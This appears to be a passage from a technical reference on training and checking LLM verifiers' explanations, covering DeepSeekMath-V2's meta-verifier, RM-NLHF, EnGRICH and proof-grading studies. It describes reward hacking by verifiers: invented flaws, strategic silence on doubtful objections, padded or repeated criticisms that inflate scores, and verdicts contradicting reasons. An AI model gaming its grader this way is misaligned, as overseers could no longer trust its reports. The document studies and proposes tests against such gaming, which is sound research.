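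Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier often picks a winner first and then praises it. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, since they come only from the text of the explanations. One-sided praise can also be accurate. "Response B names the product" is true of the advertisements, and it describes the same difference as the human complaint that A doesn't name it.

GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and ignore neutral remarks when it split up the human comments. A verifier that switches from criticizing the worse answer to praising the better one may therefore match fewer human points, even if it notices the same differences. Some of the measured decline in the consistency score could come from this change in phrasing.

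*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* provides related evidence by comparing the vocabulary of two verifiers, one trained on verdicts alone and one also rewarded for similarity to human critiques. On the same HelpSteer3 validation set, the verdict-only verifier used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the other used 4,436. The verdict-only verifier relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the other more often used words that identify a fault, such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".

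This comparison doesn't show what either verifier wrote before training, so the gap may exist because verdict-only training narrowed the vocabulary, because the human critiques widened it, or both. The before-and-after scores in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* are better evidence of a decline. Both studies come from teams at Alibaba and rely on HelpSteer3 for their human reasons, so they don't show whether proof verifiers decline in the same way.

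### Sound reasons with a wrong verdict

A verifier can also find the real error and still score the proof wrongly. Verifier C in the previous section found the repeated k in the odd-number proof but treated it as minor and gave the proof too high a score.

Wrong choices with sound critiques seem to be rare when models choose between two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al.) found that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. But the method makes this result likely, because it judges critiques by their similarity to a human critique. The human critique argues for the better answer, so a critique that argues for the other one will seldom resemble it.

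Proof grading is more prone to this failure because the judge has to decide how serious a flaw is. In *QEDBENCH*, experts and seven models graded the same set of more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Among the proofs that experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts passed, the highest rate among the seven models.

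The written comments suggest that the models were lenient partly because they often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure, while experts took off points for broken logic, missing assumptions and false premises. But the pass rates don't show whether a judge missed a flaw or identified it and treated it as minor. Only the second case is a sound explanation with a wrong verdict. The GPT-5 Mini example in the first section is a case of a missed flaw, because the model's explanation changed along with its grade.

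The researchers also tested whether partial credit or formatting caused the leniency. The judges were still lenient when asked for a strict pass or fail, so the option of giving partial credit was not responsible. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to favor proofs with more LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, but the correlations were only about 0.17 and 0.16, each accounting for less than 3% of the variation. They found no such correlation for GPT-5.2 Pro.

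### Which results can be compared

The four measurements of explanations use different definitions of a bad one.

| Study | Standard | What counts against an explanation | Do invented flaws count? | Verdicts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Human critique | Too little similarity to the human's main points | Yes | Right choices |
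| Wang and colleagues, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | List of human points | Missing a human point | No | All choices |
| Kong and colleagues | Expert's marked errors | Missing a marked error or adding a false one | Yes | All verdicts on invalid proofs |
| Elasky and colleagues | Claude Opus's reading of the judge's reasoning | Too little work to justify the verdict | Not directly | Right rejections |

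These differences can change the result for a single explanation. Suppose human reviewers made four points, and a verifier makes two of them and adds one invented flaw. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score, a kind of average of the two, is 0.57. In training, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats a critique as sound if its F1 score is above 0.5, so this one passes. If the verifier adds a second invented flaw, F1 drops to exactly 0.5 and the critique fails. Rationale consistency is 0.5 in both cases, because it counts only the human points the verifier found.

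Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26.10% and the 12.3-point drop on invalid proofs measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that proof verifiers have better reasons. The 26.10% is a share of right choices, while the 12.3 points are the penalty left after partial credit, averaged over all invalid proofs, including those the models wrongly accepted. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain, because Gemini graded both.

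Comparisons within one study are safer when the grader and the material stay the same, as with the difference between o3 and o3-mini and the decline after verdict-only training. Valid reasons that the human reviewers left out should affect both sides of such a comparison, though the shift toward praise shows that they don't always affect both equally.

Wang and colleagues rarely found flawed reasoning behind right answers on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The contrast with HelpSteer3 needs more care, even though both results come from the same study. Besides the number of possible answers, the tasks differed, since the models solved problems on MATH-500 and judged other models' answers on HelpSteer3. Mathematics also has clearer standards than a preference between two pieces of writing, so a grader is less likely to mistake a valid but unusual reason for a flaw.

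The proofs of Kong and colleagues separate some of these factors because they are mathematical and receive a two-way verdict. Models still lost about a fifth of their credit for correctly rejecting proofs when their explanations were checked. So the problem remains even when standards of correctness are clear, although these proofs are also much harder than the problems in MATH-500.

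## Training a second model to check the verifier's criticisms

In DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues tried to stop verifiers from earning reward with invented errors. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's explanations, then made that grade part of the verifier's reward.

### The first verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. They favored olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the proofs. It had no special training in theorem proving and tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise each proof over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

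Under the scoring instructions, a proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result to score 1. The verifier can therefore validly object that a proof cites a theorem without proving it, even if many mathematicians would accept the proof.

The initial verifier started as a DeepSeek model already trained in mathematical and coding reasoning. The researchers trained it using GRPO with only the format and score rewards, so its explanations didn't yet affect its reward.

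### From expert grades to a new reward

Experts then graded the initial verifier's explanations, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. Each training example for the meta-verifier consists of a problem, a proof, the verifier's explanation and the expert's grade for that explanation. The meta-verifier learned from these examples the same way the verifier had learned from scored proofs. It summarizes the faults in an explanation and then grades it, and its reward is higher the closer its grade is to the expert's.

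The meta-verifier receives the problem, the proof and the explanation. It doesn't receive a reference solution or the expert's score for the proof, so it has to work out for itself whether an objection is right.

This training doesn't check the meta-verifier's reasons either. The meta-verifier can earn full reward by giving the right grade while inventing a fault in the verifier's explanation, the same weakness it is meant to correct in the verifier. This matters less here because only the meta-verifier's grade enters the verifier's reward.

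With the meta-verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on a new reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the three parts multiply, a zero in any of them cancels the others.

The researchers also included the graded explanations in this round of training. The model received the new reward for judging proofs and, when it graded an explanation, the meta-verifier's reward for matching the expert's grade. The final verifier can therefore both judge proofs and grade explanations.

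### The grading rules

The paper's appendix gives the meta-verifier's instructions in full. The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct. It has to compare the explanation with the proof and check four things:

- whether the proof really contains the steps that the explanation attributes to it
- whether each named defect exists and the explanation analyzes it accurately
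- whether the wording is accurate
- whether the score fits the defects that the explanation names

The defects matter most, and the grade follows from them:

| Content of the explanation | Grade |
|---|---|
| Every named defect is unfounded | 0 |
| Some named defects are sound and others are unfounded | 0.5 |
| No unfounded defects, but inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit | 0.5 |
| No unfounded defects, accurate wording and a fitting score | 1 |

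The meta-verifier should ignore any praise in an explanation, even if it is for a false step. It also doesn't penalize missed errors. Under its instructions, when an explanation finds no defects, the meta-verifier should accept the explanation's analysis of errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. An explanation that reports no errors and gives a score of 1 therefore earns a grade of 1, however bad the proof is.

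The meta-verifier checks for false alarms, and only the score reward penalizes missed errors. This division is practical because the meta-verifier would need a list of the errors in the proof to penalize missed ones, which is the list the verifier is meant to produce.

### The odd-number proof again

The flawed odd-number proof from earlier in this reference uses the same k for both numbers, and its expert score is 0. Under the new reward, possible reviews of it earn the following, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules perfectly:

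| Review | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both numbers use the same k" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "4k+2 is not always even" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The invented objection now receives no reward, whereas before it received as much as the real one. Verifier C found the repeated k but called it minor and scored the proof 0.5. Its reward is 0.5 if the meta-verifier accepts that score, or 0.25 if the meta-verifier lowers the grade because the score is too high for the flaw.

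A better proof represents the numbers as 2k+1 and 2m+1 and adds them correctly but omits that k and m are integers. Suppose the expert considers this minor and scores the proof 0.5.

| Review | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The proof never says that k and m are integers" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "2k+2m+2 is not always even" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

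The second review gives the right score but invents a flaw, so it earns 0. The review that finds no errors gives the wrong score but earns 0.5. Under the score reward alone, the second review earned 1 and the other earned 0.5.

### When silence pays better than an objection

These totals imply that a verifier can get a higher reward by leaving out a doubtful objection than by raising it. This follows from the published formula and grading rules, but Shao and colleagues don't discuss it or measure it in their experiments.

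Suppose the verifier has one objection, which is sound with probability $q$. It can state the objection and lower the score to match, or report no errors and score the proof 1. If the proof has a minor flaw whether or not the objection is sound, stating the objection earns $q$ on average and reporting no errors earns 0.5. The verifier should therefore state the objection only if it is more likely sound than not.

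The verifier usually can't determine whether the proof has a flaw at all. If the only possible flaw is the one in the objection, and it is minor, stating the objection still earns $q$ on average, where $q$ is the probability that the flaw is real. Leaving it out earns 0.5 if the flaw is real and 1 if it isn't, for an average of $1 - q/2$. Stating the objection is therefore better only if $q$ is above 2/3.

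| Suspected flaw | True state of the proof if the objection is wrong | State the objection, score reward only | State the objection, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | It has a different minor flaw | Always | If $q$ is above 1/2 |
| Minor | It is correct | If $q$ is above 1/2 | If $q$ is above 2/3 |
| Fatal | It is correct | If $q$ is above 1/2 | If $q$ is above 1/2 |
| Fatal | It has a different fatal flaw | Always | Always |

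The verifier therefore has an incentive to stay silent only when the flaws are minor. When a proof is fatally flawed, reporting no errors earns no reward, so even an unlikely objection is worth stating. Some silence is also desirable, since a verifier that raises every faint suspicion is hard to use. Whether a threshold of 2/3 is too high depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm.

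The middle grade of 0.5 also partly rewards a verifier for rejecting a proof without giving a reason. If a verifier scores a fatally flawed proof 0 but names no defect, its score reward is 1. Naming no defect is inconsistent with a score of 0, so under the rules it gets a grade of 0.5, and the total is 0.5. A verifier that detects a problem but has only a 20% chance of naming it correctly would earn 0.2 on average by trying.

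Long lists of guesses could work almost as well. An explanation with ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being sound, has an 89% chance of containing at least one sound objection, and its average grade is about 0.45. But a verifier that has already named one real flaw and given the right score gains nothing by looking for another, because a second sound objection leaves the grade at 1 and an unsound one lowers it to 0.5.

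Reinforcement learning might not find these strategies. It can only strengthen behavior that the verifier already produces, and the meta-verifier may grade a rejection without reasons more harshly than its instructions require. However, verifiers do seem to produce easy acceptances early in training. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to judge proofs, using a reward for the verdict. At first the models tended to accept proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than rejections that located a flaw.

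The usual form of GRPO makes this worse because it divides each output's update by its length. If a 200-token acceptance and a 2,000-token rejection have the same positive advantage, each token of the acceptance gets ten times the weight. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing this weighting with one that treats all tokens in the group equally. DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses GRPO, so a bias toward short acceptances could add to the verifier's incentive to raise no criticisms. A verifier that accepts too often at the start of training produces many reviews without criticisms, which the reward can then reinforce.

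### How to test for silence

To test the effect of the meta-verifier's grade directly, researchers could train two verifiers from the same model on the same proofs, including the grade in only one verifier's reward. Experts would then mark every error in a new set of proofs, and the researchers would compare each verifier's criticisms with the experts' marks.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) already uses two suitable measurements. *Coverage* is the share of flawed proofs in which the verifier finds every known error. The other is the number of false errors the verifier reports per proof. Both are needed, because a verifier that never objects would report no false errors but have zero coverage. One of the paper's test sets has 200 proofs of olympiad-level and Putnam problems, with a label for each step.

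If the derivation is right, adding the meta-verifier's grade should reduce both falsely reported errors and coverage, and coverage should fall most on proofs with a true score of 0.5. If coverage holds steady while falsely reported errors fall, the incentive is too weak to matter in practice. The test should also count the proofs that the verifier rejects without naming a defect.

In the nearest published comparison, Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with GRPO, once with a reward for verdicts alone and once with a reward that also covered the explanation. They tested both versions' verdicts on 94 held-out proofs.

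| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdicts alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

The verifier trained on explanations rejected more of the invalid proofs, so the training had not taught it to leave errors unreported. But its grader saw the expert's annotations and lowered the grade when the verifier missed a marked error. That reward gives no credit for leaving errors unreported, so the result is only weak evidence about DeepSeek's version. It does suggest that grading a verifier's explanations can help it catch flawed proofs when missed errors also lower the grade.

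The 4.8-point difference is also small: it would be about two proofs if half of the 94 were invalid. Adding difficult annotated proofs and repaired versions of failed ones to the training data later raised the balanced score by another 10 points, to 79.1.

### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

Shao and colleagues report that the new reward raised the average grade of the verifier's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from its training data. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

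The average probably understates how much the criticisms improved, because explanations that name no defects pass almost automatically. If half of the explanations named no defects both before and after, and all of those received a 1, the other half would have averaged 0.70 at first and 0.92 at the end. The paper doesn't give the real proportion.

The main weakness is that the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades. Training therefore pushed the verifier toward explanations that this model grades highly. Some of the rise in grades may come from sound criticisms, and some from criticisms that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. For example, if the meta-verifier tends to accept any complaint about a missing justification, the verifier could raise its grade by making more such complaints. The paper doesn't report how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts on new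 explanations, so readers can't estimate the size of this effect. The experts who graded explanations for the training data could have settled the question by grading a sample from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

The rise could also come partly from the verifier making fewer doubtful objections, which would earn its explanations higher grades even if it found no more real errors. Unchanged accuracy makes a large shift of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a verifier that accepts ten more flawed proofs and ten more correct ones has the same overall accuracy as before. Separate figures for proofs with true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would show whether this happened.

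The result doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward either, because the final verifier was also trained on the graded explanations. Learning to spot invented defects in other explanations might have taught it to invent fewer of its own, even without the new reward. Training a verifier on the extra task with the old reward would separate the two causes.

The paper also reports strong contest results for the complete system, including its generator. It doesn't compare that system with a version trained without meta-verification, so the results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed to the final proofs.

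### Is a named error easier to check than to find?

The method depends on the meta-verifier being more reliable than the verifier it corrects. Shao and colleagues say that reviewing named issues is easier than finding them from scratch, and that models can learn to do it from fewer examples. They concluded this while using the verifier's output to help human annotators, but they don't report an experiment comparing the two tasks.

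Checking a criticism should be easier than finding an error. To find an error, a verifier has to search every step of a proof, and it may miss the error even when it reaches the right step. The meta-verifier is given the step and the alleged error. For example, to reject the criticism "4k+2 is not always even", it only has to factor 4k+2 as 2(2k+1).

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea on people. They recruited 32 college graduates, gave them five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each, and randomly assigned each participant a mix of three tasks. In the first task, participants answered a question directly. In the second, they read two answers with their reasoning, wrote a review and gave their own answer. In the third, they read two such reviews along with the original answers, reviewed the reviews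 and gave their own answer. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for reviews and 91% for reviews of reviews. All five tests showed the same pattern.

However, each review of reviews builds on four earlier pieces of work, so it should do better than one person working alone. The researchers corrected for this by taking majority votes at the lower levels, using about the same total effort.

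| Test | Vote among direct answers | Vote among reviews | Review of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

One question is worth 1.6 points, so on three of the five tests the advantage of reviewing reviews over voting among them was less than one question. The largest advantage was 4 points, in mathematics. A further level of review was tried on two of the tests and beat an equal-effort vote by 4.2 points in English reading and 2.6 points in mathematics. The experiment gives the idea some support, but most of the differences are small.

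The AI models in the same study gained less. In most settings, neither reviews nor reviews of reviews improved much on the models' first answers. On questions that the models usually got wrong, Wen and colleagues found that when one of the two reviews was right and the other wrong, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 46.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 55.7%. When both reviews were wrong, the figures fell to 4.8% and 1.6%. These are small, older models with no training for the task, so their results may be weak evidence about a trained meta-verifier. All of these experiments also measured final answers, and none required anyone to decide whether a particular named error was real.

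How hard an objection is to check depends a great deal on what it says:

| Objection | Work needed to check it |
|---|---|
| "This line of algebra is wrong" | Redo the line |
| "The lemma fails for n = 3" | Try n = 3 |
| "The lemma is false" | Prove the lemma or find a counterexample |
| "This step does not follow" | Try to derive the step from what comes before |
| "The proof never shows that a minimum exists" | Read the whole proof and decide whether the problem requires it |

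To check the third and fourth objections, the meta-verifier may have to do as much mathematics as the person or model that wrote the proof. Failing to fill a gap doesn't show that the gap is real, since a better mathematician might fill it in a line. The difficulty depends partly on how the verifier words the objection. The claim "the lemma is false" is hard to check on its own, but it becomes easy to check if the verifier adds a counterexample.

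The meta-verifier probably has the least advantage when an error involves the whole argument. Kong and colleagues sorted the invalid proofs that two models had wrongly accepted. Faulty reasoning and structural problems, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses and 84% of the smaller Intern-S2-Preview's. The researchers think such errors are hard to find because a verifier has to consider the whole argument. A meta-verifier would often have to do the same to check an objection that names one of these errors.

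People don't always agree on whether an objection is correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI verifier on 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. The verifier found the fatal flaw in every invalid proof but accepted only 8 of the valid ones. It rejected one proof because a step inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix, which fails if any of them is zero, as the problem's definition allows. The human expert had accepted the proof because matrices of this type usually have positive diagonals. Since the objection is right by the definition but wrong by the expert's unstated convention, a meta-verifier would have to guess which standard the graders prefer.

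GPT-5.5-xhigh's over-strict rejections of valid proofs pose a similar problem, because many of its complaints pointed to real omissions. A meta-verifier can easily confirm that an omission exists, but it must also judge whether the omission matters, which is the judgment the verifier got wrong.

Meta-verification checks the verifier's objections, so it can't help when the verifier raises none. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged the same proof eight times. All 24 judgments gave the proof full marks, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. A meta-verifier following DeepSeek's rules would have approved all 24 judgments because they contained no objections to check.

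Different models can also overlook the same errors. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders gave Moshkov and colleagues' system one point each for its solutions to Problems 3 and 6. Both the system's own verifiers and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave those solutions more credit. A meta-verifier that shares the verifier's training data, as DeepSeek's does, seems likely to miss many of the same errors.

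### Later systems that reuse parts of the method

Several groups have since adopted parts of DeepSeek's design, and Moshkov and colleagues come closest to an open version of the whole system. They fine-tuned one Nemotron model on 414,890 examples, including 236,360 of ordinary verification and 52,016 of meta-verification. They trained another model with reinforcement learning to write proofs, using a reward similar to DeepSeek's. They removed the part of DeepSeek's reward, including a meta-verification grade, that its generator earns for accurately reviewing its own proof.

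During the search for proofs, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments by two of the models gave it full marks. The paper describes no step in which a model checks those two models' objections. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Meta-verification during reinforcement learning or search is therefore not necessary for a result at this level. The researchers didn't test a version with it, so it might still have helped.

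The model trained on meta-verification examples was also the strictest. The researchers tested the models on 300 proofs, using the verdicts of the jury of three outside models as the standard. When a proof needed eight perfect judgments out of eight to be accepted, the fine-tuned model accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 31.6% for the original Nemotron. It also rejected 69.1% of the correct ones, compared with 22.8%. The model became more critical rather than silent, but it learned by imitating examples and never trained on DeepSeek's reward. Its training data also included more than four times as many ordinary verification examples, which could explain the change.

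Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They trained their model on about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them, and the paper mentions no meta-verification examples. The model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 olympiad problems with only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale generated the training examples, so the model may have benefited indirectly from how DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was trained.

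The open *ProofVerifier* models were also trained without a meta-verifier. Training on verdicts raised the largest model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on the researchers' own test set. During training, another language model read the explanations and canceled the reward if it found repetition, loops or abrupt conclusions, but it didn't check the mathematics. The researchers added this check because explanations had begun to degenerate while their verdicts still earned rewards, and the verifier often collapsed 5 to 10 training steps later. A check can therefore keep training stable without testing whether the objections are true.

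Others have applied DeepSeek's reward beyond mathematics. Zhang and colleagues use it to train image verifiers, with a meta-verifier that checks whether the faults named in the explanation are actually in the image. In *CAPE*, Ball (2025) applies the same three-part product to verifiers of arguments, proofs and code. He reports that verifiers reported far fewer nonexistent issues with meta-verification, but he doesn't explain how he counted them, so his result can't independently confirm DeepSeek's.

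## Scoring explanations against human criticisms

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge on its own whether an objection is right. In 2026, several groups gave the grading model a human-written critique of the same work to compare with the explanation. Deciding whether two texts make the same points takes less knowledge of the subject than checking each point from scratch.

Wang and colleagues measured how much human critiques help models judge a verifier's explanations in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduces the RM-NLHF training method. They took 49 comparisons of two answers from HelpSteer3, each with a verifier's explanation, and labeled by hand whether the explanation correctly identified problems in the answers. Three models then tried to reproduce the labels, first unaided, then by comparing all the points in the explanation with all the points in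 the human critique, and finally by comparing only the core points, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice between the answers.

| Grading model | Unaided | All points (F1) | Core points (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's unaided and core-point scores correspond to 36 and 45 correct labels out of 49, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 60–84% and 81–97%. The human critique probably helps, but the sample is too small to measure the gain precisely. GPT-4o mini did worse than random guessing when unaided. That could happen if most of the explanations were flawed and the model approved nearly all of them, in which case a rule that rejected everything would score well.

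A human critique lists points that the explanation should contain, so the grading model can also take off credit when the explanation misses an error. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not penalize missed errors.

### What each score rewards

The advertisements for "Tips" from earlier in this reference show how the scores differ. The human reviewers made four points: response A never names the product, uses hashtags and goes over the character limit, while response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Suppose a verifier rightly prefers B and gives five reasons in this order:

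1. Response A never names the product.
2. Response B uses appealing emoji.
3. Response A goes over the character limit.
4. Response B has a clear heading.
5. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Three of the five reasons match a human point, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. This explanation therefore passes RM-NLHF's threshold of 0.5. The scoring model, GPT-5 mini, would probably also set aside the emoji and the heading as minor, which would raise F1 to 0.86. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini over the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro because it costs $2 per million tokens instead of $15.

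In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues turn the one-to-one matching behind their rationale consistency score into a reward that also depends on the order of the reasons. The verifier lists its reasons with the most important first, and the explanation reward is the list's average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k \, I_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of human points, $I_k$ is 1 if the reason in position $k$ matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. In the example, the matches are in positions 1, 3 and 5, so the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4, or 0.57. If the verifier put the three matching reasons first, it would score 0.75. If it put the emoji and the heading first, it would score 0.36.

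Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, score an explanation against a list of key points that a model generates for each comparison. That model learned from human critiques what such a list should contain. A second model then labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the explanation addresses the point but gets it wrong. With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing ones and $e$ incorrect ones, the score is

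$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the key points for the advertisements are the four human ones, the verifier matches three and misses the one about hashtags, so $q$ is 6/7, or 0.86. If it had instead claimed that response A stays within the limit, $m$ would be 2, $u$ and $e$ would each be 1, and the score would fall to 4/7, or 0.57.

The table shows how changes to the explanation affect its score under each of the four formulas, assuming that every match is judged correctly and that F1 counts all reasons.

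| Explanation | Recall | F1 | Average precision | Key-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five reasons above | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Leaves out the character limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Claims that A stays within the limit | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Adds five invented flaws at the end | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

All four scores fall when the verifier omits a real problem, which weakens the incentive to stay silent that DeepSeek's reward created. Suppose the verifier has named two of the four key points, has missed the hashtags and is unsure about the character limit. Saying that response A exceeds the limit gives a key-point score of 0.86 if that is right and 0.57 if it is wrong, while leaving the limit out gives 0.67. Stating the objection therefore raises the expected score whenever it is more than one-third likely to be right. With DeepSeek's reward, the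 threshold for a minor flaw was one-half or two-thirds.

As the last row shows, invented flaws lower F1, but they don't change the key-point score unless they concern a key point, and they don't change average precision if they come after the last matching reason. Training a verifier on either of the latter two scores therefore doesn't directly discourage such false alarms, the problem DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to fix. It even slightly encourages longer lists, because an extra reason at the end can't lower the score and might raise it.

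The published results don't show whether verifiers report errors that don't exist. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* counted seven kinds of flaw, and this wasn't one of them.

### How verifiers gamed the scores

Wang and colleagues first trained RM-NLHF with recall alone. Recall over all points had been the most accurate score in the 49-example test, agreeing with the hand labels 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro computed it. But in training, the verifier learned to produce too many criticisms so that some would match. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The 49-example test could not have revealed this problem, because its explanations came from a verifier that had not been trained to maximize the score.

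F1 removed the reward for long lists, but when the researchers trained for longer, the verifier began to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became very long, its explanation reward rose implausibly and its verdict reward declined. Repetition raises precision if the scoring model counts each copy as a match. In the advertisement example, nine more copies of "Response A never names the product" would raise precision from 3/5 to 12/14. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

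One-to-one pairing, as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, blocks this trick because only one copy can match the human point. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the explanations, the verifier gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not require the two to agree.

### Data without human critiques

Most preference datasets record which answer people preferred but not why. Of the 164,062 comparisons in RM-NLHF's main training set, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. To test whether they could reward explanations where critiques were available and only verdicts elsewhere, the researchers split HelpSteer3 in half and hid one half's critiques. This mixture did worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals.

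RM-NLHF uses a model called MetaRM to predict the reward when there is no human critique. MetaRM is a copy of the verifier with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It is trained on eight outputs from the untrained verifier for each HelpSteer3 comparison, scored against the human critiques. A correct verdict earns 1 and a sound explanation adds a bonus, so any amount MetaRM predicts above 1 becomes the bonus. For an output with a correct verdict, a prediction of 1.4 gives a bonus of 0.4, and a prediction of 0.8 gives none.

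MetaRM has to keep training alongside the verifier. It is initially trained only on explanations from the untrained verifier, and the verifier's explanations change as training proceeds. When the researchers froze MetaRM, its scores agreed less and less with scores based on human critiques. They therefore update it at every training step on new explanations for the comparisons that have human critiques, then use it to score explanations for the comparisons that don't.

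The table shows average verdict accuracy across seven benchmarks in the half-and-half experiment. All versions used human critiques for the first half of the data.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict plus frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict plus updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Updating the MetaRM improved scores by less than a point in both cases. Updating it too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over the data each time, lowered the Qwen model's score to 54.1%, below that of the version with a frozen MetaRM.

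Li and colleagues address the same shortage with EnGRICH, which keeps the individual points of each human critique, whereas MetaRM compresses each critique into one number. During preparation, Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a list of key points. A smaller model then learns to produce such lists from the question and the two answers, without seeing the critique or which answer people preferred, so it can write key points for any comparison.

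This key-point writer continues to train alongside the verifier. Its reward is higher when explanations with correct verdicts score better on its key points than explanations with wrong ones. Where human critiques exist, its key points must also rank explanations with equally good verdicts in the same order as the human points do. When the key-point writer was frozen, average verdict accuracy for a verifier based on Gemma 3 12B fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, below the 67.4% of a verifier trained on verdicts alone, without an explanation reward.

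The cause is probably different from MetaRM's drift. The key-point writer never receives the verifier's explanations, so changes in them can't make its input unfamiliar. But it started from HelpSteer3 examples and then had to handle safety questions, instruction following and other material from different datasets. The model that labels key points as matched, missing or incorrect does receive the explanations. Li and colleagues kept it frozen throughout and found it consistently accurate, even with fewer human critiques. Comparing an explanation with a written list may therefore stay more reliable during training than predicting a score for the whole explanation.

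In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues use a model to fill in the missing references. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merges the comments of three human reviewers into one explanation. For datasets that record only a preference, Gemini is shown which answer was preferred and writes a justification. During training, the open model gpt-oss-120b checks the verifier's explanation against this reference.

A justification written to fit a known answer may not be the reason people actually had. Gemini is instructed to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it finds no more important difference between the answers. A reference justification could therefore be that an answer has a bulleted list, a kind of reason that Lai and colleagues treat as spurious when a verifier gives it.

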